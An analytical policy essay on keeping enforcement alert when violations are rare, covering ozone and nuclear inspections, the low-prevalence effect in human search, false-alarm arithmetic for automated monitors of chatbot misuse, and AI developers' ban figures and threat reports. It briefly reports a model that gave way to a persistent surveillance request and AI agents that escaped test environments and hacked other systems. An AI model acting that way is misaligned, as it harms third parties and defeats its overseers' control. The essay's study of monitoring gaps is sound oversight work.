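The scientists who discovered the violation did not work for the treaty's enforcers. NOAA and a second network, which NASA helps to fund, measure these gases for research on ozone and climate, so they had reasons to continue even if every country complied. A treaty inspectorate that only looked for violations would have had more trouble justifying its budget in years when it found none. But research budgets also have opponents, and the networks had gaps. Scientists could not say where the rest of the increase came from because no station was close enough to most other industrial regions.

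Detection also took about six years. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay because the damage depends on how much gas accumulates over decades, so a few years of illegal production only slows its recovery. Six years would be far too long to detect a project to build a biological weapon. CFC-11 is also unusually easy to detect, since it mixes through the atmosphere and lasts for about half a century. Designers of AI treaties would need to work out whether a forbidden AI project would leave any comparable trace.

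### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes closest to the commitment recommended in work on inspection games. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Traditionally, the type and amount of material at a site determined how often they visited, and a clean inspection did not cancel the next one. For example, the agency aimed to check unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium about once a month if there was enough for a bomb, and spent reactor fuel about every three months.

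The funding resembles pool punishment. Member states owe compulsory contributions, and one that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the agency's general conference. This is a mild second-order punishment, and wealthy members can still pay late or hold down the total. From the mid-1980s until 2003, members generally allowed the budget no growth beyond inflation, although the agency had more material to safeguard. Members kept funding inspections for decades while nearly all of them found nothing wrong, but did not pay for as many as the agency's growing duties required.

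The schedule covered only sites that governments had declared. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and reported no diversion of material, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The next year the agency did better in North Korea, where laboratory analysis of samples suggested that the government had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to hidden waste sites. North Korea refused access to those sites, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning but failed to agree on a response that worked.

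The discovery in Iraq led the agency to seek wider powers, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Countries can choose whether to sign. The agency now carries out fewer routine inspections in countries that have signed and where it finds no evidence of secret activity. This frees inspectors for harder cases, but years of clean findings can once again reduce the number of visits.

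## Do inspectors and automated monitors still notice violations once they are rare?

Inspectors can overlook a violation in front of them even when their agency keeps its budget and sends them out on schedule. The risk grows as the *base rate* (the share of inspected cases that are real violations) falls. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who study how people search images, because radiologists and airport screeners look for things that are almost never there. A radiologist in North America who screens 1,000 women for breast cancer can expect three or four cases, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016).

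### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 people look for tools in cluttered pictures. In one condition, each person searched 2,000 pictures, of which only 20 (1%) contained a tool. People missed tools about four times as often in this condition as when half the pictures contained one, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on cancer screening. In a second experiment, people missed 11% of common targets, 25% of rarer ones and 52% of very rare ones.

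Radiologists have far more at stake than laboratory volunteers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted mammogram. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. Their false alarm rate was higher in that session (27%, against 20% in normal work), but the difference could be due to chance.

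All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work, so those tumours were visible enough to detect. A clinic differs from a laboratory in more than its base rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. However, Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they think the patients are real. Wolfe reports a similar pattern among specialists who check cervical smears, and Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained airport staff also miss rare targets.

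Detection gets much worse when targets appear well under 1% of the time. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed about 200 million searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs report in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* that the detection rate varied with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

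That curve has to flatten somewhere, since the detection rate can't fall below zero, so it can't be extrapolated to violations that occur once in a million cases. Players may also have missed rare items because they had little practice at recognising them. An inspector who has never seen an illegal training run would also lack that practice.

### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

When targets are rare, people give up on each search earlier. They look at fewer objects in each image before deciding that it contains no target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also want stronger evidence before calling something a target. In simple tasks, people miss some targets because, after pressing the "absent" key hundreds of times, they press it again out of habit.

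Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell targets from harmless objects (their *sensitivity*) from how much evidence they demand (their *criterion*). Suppose an inspector gives every case a suspicion score. The scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of violations follow the same curve with a mean of 2. Sensitivity is the distance between the two means, and the criterion is the score above which the inspector reports a case. If the base rate is b and a miss costs m times as much as a false alarm, the inspector minimises the total cost by reporting a case only when its score is at least

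(1 − b) / (bm)

times as likely to come from a violation as from a harmless case.

If a missed violation and a false report are equally bad, that ratio is 1 when b = 50%. The inspector then reports every score above 1, which catches 84% of violations and wrongly reports 16% of harmless cases. When b = 1%, the ratio is 99 and the cutoff rises to 3.3. The inspector now wrongly reports only 0.05% of harmless cases but catches just 10% of violations, even though they can tell the two apart as well as before.

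Demanding more evidence is therefore sensible when both errors are equally bad, and Evans and colleagues think the habit serves people well in most of life. It becomes a mistake when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cutoff at a 1% base rate goes back to 1. At a base rate of one in a million, a miss has to be about a million times as bad for the same to happen. A pandemic could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary inspection, but inspectors bear little of that loss and have to face the angry company after every false alarm.

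The experiments fit this account well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. At low base rates, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), a very large effect. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals seemed no less affected than novices.

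The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data. Most studies used base rates between 2% and 5%, and few tested rates below 1%, which an AI inspectorate would face nearly all the time.

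Feedback made the shift larger. People who learned after every picture whether they had been right needed much more evidence before reporting that they had found something than people who got no feedback, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Most real inspectors get far less feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much they miss.

### When the definition of a violation grows

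People can also make the opposite error. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked participants which dots were blue, on a range from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. This happened even when the experimenters warned them about it and paid them to resist.

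An enforcement body whose staff behaved this way would expand its idea of a violation as serious ones disappeared. Inspectors who once looked for secret training runs might start to treat late paperwork as a grave breach. That would give them something to do and something to report to the legislature, which could help an agency survive quiet years. But it would also leave less time to search for serious violations, and companies penalized for trivial lapses have less reason to cooperate. The yearly count of violations could stay level even as serious ones fell to zero.

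Feedback seems to largely determine whether people miss rare cases or widen the category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reproduced the widening when participants judged coloured dots and similar items without feedback, and the usual misses when participants received feedback. The evidence from search tasks is less clear. In studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback stopped people from becoming stricter about what counted but did not reliably make them more lenient. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested 106 people on a visual search and found that feedback determined whether they missed rare cases or widened the category.

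Not everyone widens a category when examples of it become rare. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite work in which people who saw fewer overweight bodies began to judge average ones as overweight, and other work in which some participants, particularly older adults, did not change their judgements. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites findings that the effect depends on social context. All these experiments tested individuals over a short period. An agency has written rules, lawyers and appeals, which might hold a definition in place or help spread a new one.

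The same regime could plausibly make both errors. An inspector who suspects a data centre of hiding a training run will probably find out whether the suspicion was right, and that feedback makes misses more likely. An official who has to decide whether a borderline model "cannot be released safely" may never find out whether the decision was right, which makes the official more likely to widen the definition.

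### One real flag in a thousand

Software can check every conversation with a chatbot, which no human staff could do, but a low base rate causes trouble for software as well. Suppose one conversation in a million is a real violation. A monitor flags 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it will flag the one violation almost certainly, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. The general rule is

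odds that a flag is real = odds before the check × (detection rate / false alarm rate).

Here the odds of a violation before the check are one to 999,999. A flag from the monitor multiplies them by 990, to about one to 1,010, so 99.9% of flags are false alarms even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of cases correctly.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% leaves the share of flags that are real violations at about one in 1,000, whereas cutting the false alarm rate tenfold raises it to about one in 100. A developer that publishes only the share of dangerous requests its classifier catches therefore omits the false alarm rate, which determines how much work its reviewers have. Outsiders also need to know how much traffic the monitor covers. A 99% detection rate on four-fifths of a company's traffic is 79% overall. No company's monitor covers open-weight models.

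A second monitor can help in two ways, depending on how the developer combines it with the first. The table assumes that both monitors have the same error rates and make their errors independently.

| Rule for flagging a conversation | Violations flagged | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 99% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both monitors must flag it | 98% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
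| Either monitor can flag it | 99.99% | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Requiring both monitors to flag a conversation lowers detection by one percentage point and removes nearly all the false flags. The second monitor has to check only the conversations the first one flagged, so even if it needs 100 times as much computing per conversation, it adds only about 10% to the computing bill.

Adding a second monitor greatly reduces human work. If a company has 10 million conversations a day and ten of them are violations, people have to review about 10,000 flags a day with one monitor. At five minutes each, that takes 833 hours, or more than 100 full-time reviewers. With two monitors, they review about 20 flags a day, which takes one person less than two hours.

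Real monitors will not be fully independent. Any of them may flag a virologist who asks about her own research, for example. If every monitor would flag a tenth of the false positives, about 100 false flags per million conversations survive the second check, and about one in 100 of the remaining flags is real. That share is still ten times higher than with one monitor. Similar software trained on similar examples would do worse.

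The workload also stays the same as violations become rarer. If violations at this company fell tenfold, to one a day, a single monitor would still produce 10,000 flags. Reviewers would spend about 840 hours on each real violation instead of 84. A manager would see a hundred people finding one case a day, and the obvious ways to save money would be to dismiss some of the reviewers or make the monitor less sensitive.

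Airports have run this kind of system for years, with much higher error rates. Modern machines catch 75% to 90% of explosives in cabin bags and raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). At 6%, a million harmless bags produce 60,000 false alarms. Airports cope because a screener is already looking at each image and colleagues can open a suspicious bag. For a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 600,000 false alarms a day.

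### The people who review the flags

A monitor with fixed settings applies the same threshold to its millionth conversation as to its first, and it processes every conversation to the end. In that respect it avoids the failures that Wolfe and colleagues found in people. But if people then decide which flags are real, they face the same problem of finding a rare target. With one monitor, one in 1,000 of the flags a reviewer sees is real, a lower rate than in nearly all the experiments.

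If a monitor flagged 99% of violations but reviewers missed 30% of the real ones, as the radiologists did in their normal work, the whole system would catch only 69%. A second automated check could filter the flags so that about half of those reaching reviewers were real violations. If reviewers then missed 12%, as the radiologists did in the session, the system would catch 86%, even after counting the few violations the filter loses. These error rates come from mammography, and reviewing conversations may be easier or harder.

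Operators who have seen many false alarms also come to distrust the machine and start to ignore its other alarms, a "cry wolf" effect for which Huegli and colleagues cite several studies. Their own experiment tested a less obvious problem. They recruited 112 professional screeners at an international airport and included 99 in the analysis. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 X-ray images while a simulated explosives detector marked suspicious areas in red. For some screeners, all the false alarms fell on bags that contained nothing forbidden, while for others they fell on bags that held a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image.

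In an experiment by Huegli and colleagues, baggage screeners missed more knives when the machine had marked the wrong part of the bag. The researchers had expected this, because a marked area draws attention away from the rest of the image. A reviewer of AI conversations might likewise clear the sentence that set off the monitor and overlook something worse further down. But about a quarter of the images contained a forbidden object, so the experiment can't show what happens to screeners who almost never find one.

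Huegli and colleagues suggest that airports could send every bag with an alarm straight to a more thorough search, instead of letting the first screener decide. An AI developer can do something similar by letting the monitor act without waiting for a person, though it can automate blocking much more easily than punishment. At the company with 10 million conversations a day, a single monitor would act wrongly about 10,000 times a day. If it only refused to answer, most of those users would be annoyed and rephrase the question. If it suspended their accounts or called the police, the company would soon have to switch it off.

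Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their misses were independent, because some violations are hard for everyone to spot. With independent misses, two reviewers who each miss 30% of violations would together miss only 9%, provided either could raise the alarm. But eight of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed at work were also missed by at least one reader in the later session. Having reviewers work as a pair may reduce the benefit further. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planting known targets among the real cases can also help.

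Reviewers' mistakes can also end up in the monitor's training data. Developers need examples of real violations to train a monitor, and a successful regime supplies very few. If a company retrains its monitor on its reviewers' decisions, each violation they wrongly dismiss becomes an example of a harmless conversation. With ten violations a day and a 30% miss rate, about three a day would be mislabeled this way, training the monitor to ignore similar violations.

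## How well are today's AI rules complied with, and what do low violation counts show?

AI companies and regulators usually publish the number of violations they found, because nobody knows how many took place. A low number could mean that nearly everyone obeys the rules, or that the enforcer misses most violations.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) shows why a violation count alone cannot establish how well people comply. In its model, an authority hires an inspector and sees only how many offenders the inspector catches, not how hard the inspector looks or how many people offend. Potential offenders know their chances of getting caught and weigh them as in Becker's model.

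The number caught is the number of violators multiplied by the detection probability. As the inspector looks harder, each violator is more likely to be caught, but fewer people violate, so the number caught usually rises at first and then falls. The table shows this for a million people, using the exponential gains from the earlier deterrence example and a penalty of 100.

| Detection probability | Violators | Violators caught |
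|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 966,000 | 3,400 |
| 10% | 368,000 | 36,800 |
| 50% | 6,700 | 3,400 |
| 100% | 45 | 45 |

An authority that learns of 3,400 offenders can't tell whether 6,700 people broke the rule or nearly everyone did. Even if it learns of only 45, the inspector could be catching every violator, or could be doing almost no work and missing 999,500 of them.

If the authority pays an inspector by the number of people caught, the inspector will catch 3,400 people by looking less hard, because that takes less effort than the other way of catching the same number. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that no reward based on the number caught can then raise the detection probability above the level at which that number peaks. In the example, this leaves at least 37% of people violating. Raising the penalty tenfold doesn't help, because the number caught then peaks at a detection probability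 of 1% instead of 10%, and 37% still violate. An inspector who cares strongly about preventing violations will look harder than this, whatever the pay.

An outsider can learn more by watching how the number caught changes with the inspector's effort. If the detection probability in the example doubles from 0.35% to 0.7%, the number caught nearly doubles, to about 6,500. If it rises from 50% to 60%, the number caught falls from 3,400 to 1,500. So if an enforcer looks harder and still catches more people after potential violators have had time to react, compliance is probably far from near-perfect. An independent check on the same people can also help.

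### Bans on AI accounts

AI developers write the rules for using their own models, look for violations and decide what to publish about them. Anthropic publishes the most regular figures. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It then banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

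That is nearly an eightfold rise in six months. It may have happened because Claude, Anthropic's model, had more users, because more of them broke the rules, or because Anthropic got better at catching them. The reasons for a ban may also have changed. In 2025 the company described bans for breaking its usage policy, which covers malicious use. Its 2026 pages also list breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. The count may therefore include people who did nothing malicious, such as a student in Moscow who asked Claude for help with homework.

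Breaches of Anthropic's rules on access to Claude seem to be common. *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav, reports a calculation that the newspaper Vedomosti made from Anthropic's stock-market filing. It found that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue between January and September 2026 came from people who resold access without permission or used Claude where it is unavailable. Anthropic explained that finding and blocking these accounts takes time, and that they keep paying until they are blocked. A customer's country is presumably easier to check than a customer's intentions, so this is not an encouraging sign for rules that depend on intentions.

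Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, or about one in nine. If the bans that users didn't appeal were wrong equally often, 1.2 million bans in total were mistaken. The real figure is probably lower, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal.

The kind of misuse that matters most here is a small part of the total. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account by how much the model seemed to help and how much harm could result. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They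 also chose these accounts because the company had enough detail to classify them, so the sample is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

Threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. It also admits that its safeguards worked unevenly. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request and then gave way when the user persisted, and in another it complied over many sessions without anyone intervening.

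Detection sometimes came too late to stop the harm. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to help build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the design work but not the surveillance, because the finished system used other models running on local computers.

OpenAI publishes similar reports. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A year later it described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to polish and pitch articles under the names of invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that real news outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and that OpenAI didn't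 disclose how many accounts were involved.

Outsiders help developers find some of these operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources, alongside internal monitoring, among the ways the company finds misuse. An outside tip may show that the developer's monitoring missed an operation, or only that the partner noticed it sooner. Neither company could use such tips to estimate how many operations nobody noticed, because a partner such as WhatsApp sees only the scams that reach its own service.

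### New York City's hiring law

No government auditor has checked the developers' figures, but one has checked how New York City enforces Local Law 144, which guards against discrimination rather than catastrophe. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Each year, an employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

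Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

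The evidence also doesn't show that nearly everyone was breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so they can't tell a violator from a company outside the law's scope. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

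The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. In an early set of 13 reports, 96% of the results passed a common rule of thumb for discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. An employer with a worse result has a reason not to publish it, because candidates or federal regulators could use it in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* puts the largest penalty for hiding an audit at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

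New York City received very few complaints under its AI hiring law, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcement. His staff had made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of them never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

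The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city had caught about 6% of them. They may not all be real, since nobody has tested them in court.

The 32 companies were also an unusually law-abiding group. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the companies' names from studies of employers that had published an audit. The sample therefore left out companies that had not published one, which are the most likely to be hiding a violation.

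Suppose one violation in ten leads somebody to complain, a quarter of complaints reach the department, and its reviewers recognise 6% of the violations they examine. Multiplying these rates gives a detection chance of about 0.15%. Even if the department imposed the full $547,500, the expected penalty would be about $800 a year, which is probably less than an audit costs. The one-in-ten figure is a generous guess, because job applicants rarely know what software read their applications.

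The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and regular checks that employers renew their audits. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

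*Null Compliance* says the department has no power to look for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows the city to do so, but that it seldom does. They are probably right about the law, since the city reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

The department now has more money. It has about 450 staff to enforce many laws, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, plans to add 71. A new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million. The expansion seems to be due more to a new mayor and a more aggressive commissioner than to the number of recorded violations. The biggest result so far is a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. If the department uses these resources to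 investigate hiring software, recorded violations of Local Law 144 will probably rise, but that would be poor evidence that employers were behaving worse.

### Laws on frontier AI

The laws closest to the proposals in earlier sections are very new and apply to developers of the most capable models. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The absence of fines in the first year is not evidence either way about compliance, because the Commission could not yet impose any.

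On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Opening an investigation would not establish that either company broke the law, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, these incidents would count as zero violations even though they were serious.

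The Commission got these leads from the companies' own disclosures. This is an unreliable way to find violations, because a developer that expects every admission to prompt an investigation has a reason to admit less. The next year's violation count would then fall even though behaviour had not changed. A duty to report helps only if a company that stays silent runs a real risk of exposure, perhaps by an employee or the victim of the hack.

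California also relies on reporting. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a plan, but they may need access to its internal records to find out whether it followed the plan. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, doesn't take effect until January 2027, so nobody can have violated it yet.

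### DNA synthesis screening

Rules on screening DNA orders are also mostly new or voluntary. The American policy described earlier dates from November 2026 and leaves out private buyers. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2024, and the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in December 2025.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promise to screen both orders and customers, and the consortium has put their share of the market at roughly 80%. That is a share of business, so the remaining 20% could include a large number of small companies. The figure also doesn't show whether members screen as they promised.

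An outside test gave a much worse picture. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers in 2023, and 36 of them shipped DNA that screening was meant to catch. The suppliers might reasonably have trusted these buyers, who were biosecurity researchers, so the test doesn't show that 36 suppliers would have served a terrorist, but it does show that a promise to screen is weak evidence of what a supplier will stop. Few of these companies were legally required to screen at the time, so an official count of violations would have been close to zero.

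### Where outsiders looked

| Rules | Enforcer | How the enforcer learns of violations | What an outside check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' usage policies | The developer | Its own monitoring, plus tips | Some operations, but no estimate of the total missed |
| Local Law 144 | A city department | Mostly complaints | At least 17 potential problems where the city found one |
| EU and US frontier AI laws | The European Commission and state authorities | Largely developers' reports and disclosures | Too early to judge |
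| DNA screening | Mostly the suppliers themselves | Suppliers' own checks | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the test orders |

Outsiders twice tested companies that an enforcer or industry body had vouched for, and both times they found many more failures than it had reported. Two cases are a small sample, and people tend to commission audits of systems they already distrust, so other enforcers may be doing better. Even so, the gaps are large enough to make the original figures weak evidence of compliance.

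Local Law 144 depends most heavily on complaints, which suit it badly because the people it protects can't see violations. The victim of an ordinary fraud eventually notices that the money is gone. A secret training run or a biological weapons project would also be hidden from the people who might complain. Developers' monitoring of their own models has a real advantage here, because it can start an investigation without a complaint.

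Even with better inspections, regulators would have trouble proving near-perfect compliance by counting violations. If inspectors had checked 32 companies at random, missed nothing and found no violations, the true violation rate could still have been as high as 9% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one inspection in 10,000 would find a violation takes about 30,000 inspections that find none. A regulator that inspected each of 20 AI developers every month would need 125 years to do that many.

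None of these regimes has yet shown near-perfect compliance, and the frontier laws have barely begun to operate. Nobody has therefore seen an AI regime succeed and then decay. The prediction that one would decay after succeeding is based on models of enforcement and on experience in other fields, such as malaria control.

New York shows that an enforcer can behave as those models predict without first succeeding. The city had few complaints and few recorded violations and saw no sign of a widespread problem, so it declined to search more widely. It could have made the same decision if every employer had obeyed the law.

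## How can enforcers be kept alert when there is little to catch?

Paying inspectors for each violation they catch gives them a reason to stay alert, but only until everyone obeys the rules and the pay stops. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model this problem for inspectors of AI companies and recommend paying them for vigilance instead.

### Bounties and vigilant pay

In the model, a government licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to hire one. A diligent regulator spends 1 unit on better tools and staff and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lazy one spends nothing and catches none. Companies see how hard their regulator works before deciding how safe to be, but the government can't tell which regulators are diligent. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and others are safe only under a diligent regulator.

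Under *bounty incentives*, the government pays a regulator 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Under *vigilant incentives*, it pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's earnings after costs.

| How companies behave | Bounty, diligent | Bounty, lazy | Vigilant, diligent | Vigilant, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
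| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

(A diligent regulator of unsafe companies keeps its vigilant pay only 36% of the time. This is 60% squared, presumably because it has to catch two competing companies.)

With a bounty of 1.2, a diligent regulator loses money even when every company is unsafe, because a 60% chance of earning 1.2 is worth only 0.72. A bounty of 2 would solve that problem. But if companies act safely whenever their regulator is diligent, no bounty is large enough, because a diligent regulator never catches anyone. Regulators therefore stay lazy, so companies remain unsafe.

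Vigilant pay works against these companies because a regulator keeps the payment if it is diligent and prevents their violations, but loses it if it is lazy and misses them. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence. Bova and colleagues argue that governments have to fund a deterrent whether or not anyone is breaking the rules.

Vigilant pay fails, however, if companies are safe whatever the regulator does. A lazy regulator then has nothing to miss, so it keeps the full 1.2, while a diligent one is left with 0.2. This can easily happen after a period of success. While regulators are diligent, companies that are always safe behave exactly like those that are safe only when watched, so companies can drift between the two strategies unnoticed. Regulators then become lazy, some companies take advantage, and diligence pays better again only after violations return. In the simulations,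 vigilant pay keeps many regulators diligent, but never all of them.

The published version, *Both eyes open* (2024), calls the regulators "auditors" and renames bounties "adversarial incentives", but keeps the same payoffs. It adds that combining the two kinds of pay only weakens the effect of vigilant pay, and that the benefits are smaller with ten AI companies in the market than with 50. Both versions find that a government inspectorate with the same detection rate would deter unsafe companies more reliably, but the model assumes the inspectorate never becomes lazy.

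Bova and colleagues still prefer private regulators, because a government would also slow down low-risk companies. They accept that this drawback matters less when an accident would greatly harm outsiders. The case for a public inspectorate is therefore stronger when a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, provided something keeps the inspectorate diligent.

Vigilant pay also depends on somebody discovering what the regulator missed. If companies are safe only when watched and the government discovers a share d of misses, diligence is worthwhile for the regulator when d times the payment exceeds the cost of diligence. If the payment is 1.2 times that cost, the government has to discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers only 10%, the payment has to be more than ten times the cost, or the government has to fine negligent regulators as well as take back their pay.

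Bova and colleagues expect governments to discover what inspectors missed by monitoring AI incidents. But incident reports may be incomplete. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the European Union's most authoritative guidance on what developers must report doesn't bind companies or courts. And if the incident is a pandemic, it comes too late to be a useful test of the inspector.

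### Planting violations

An overseer can find out whether an enforcer is alert before the enforcer misses a real violation. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check the till herself and pays Bob to check each night whether the money in it matches the bills. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he can make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

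In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. He now has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Rahman then considers a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. If Friday always works, Robinson already knows what he would find, so he won't go to the trouble of checking. But if Robinson never checks, Friday has no reason to work. The owner therefore has to ask Friday to shirk occasionally, without telling Robinson. Suppose a check costs Robinson 1 and the owner asks Friday to shirk 1% of the time. Robinson's payments under Rahman's formula are then as follows.

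| Robinson's report | Owner asked Friday to work (99%) | Owner asked Friday to shirk (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Friday worked | 1.01 | 0 |
| Friday shirked | 0 | 100 |

If Robinson checks, he always reports correctly and earns an average of 2, or 1 after the cost of checking. He also ends up with 1 if he never checks and always reports that Friday worked, or always reports that Friday shirked. Raising both payments slightly makes checking the better choice.

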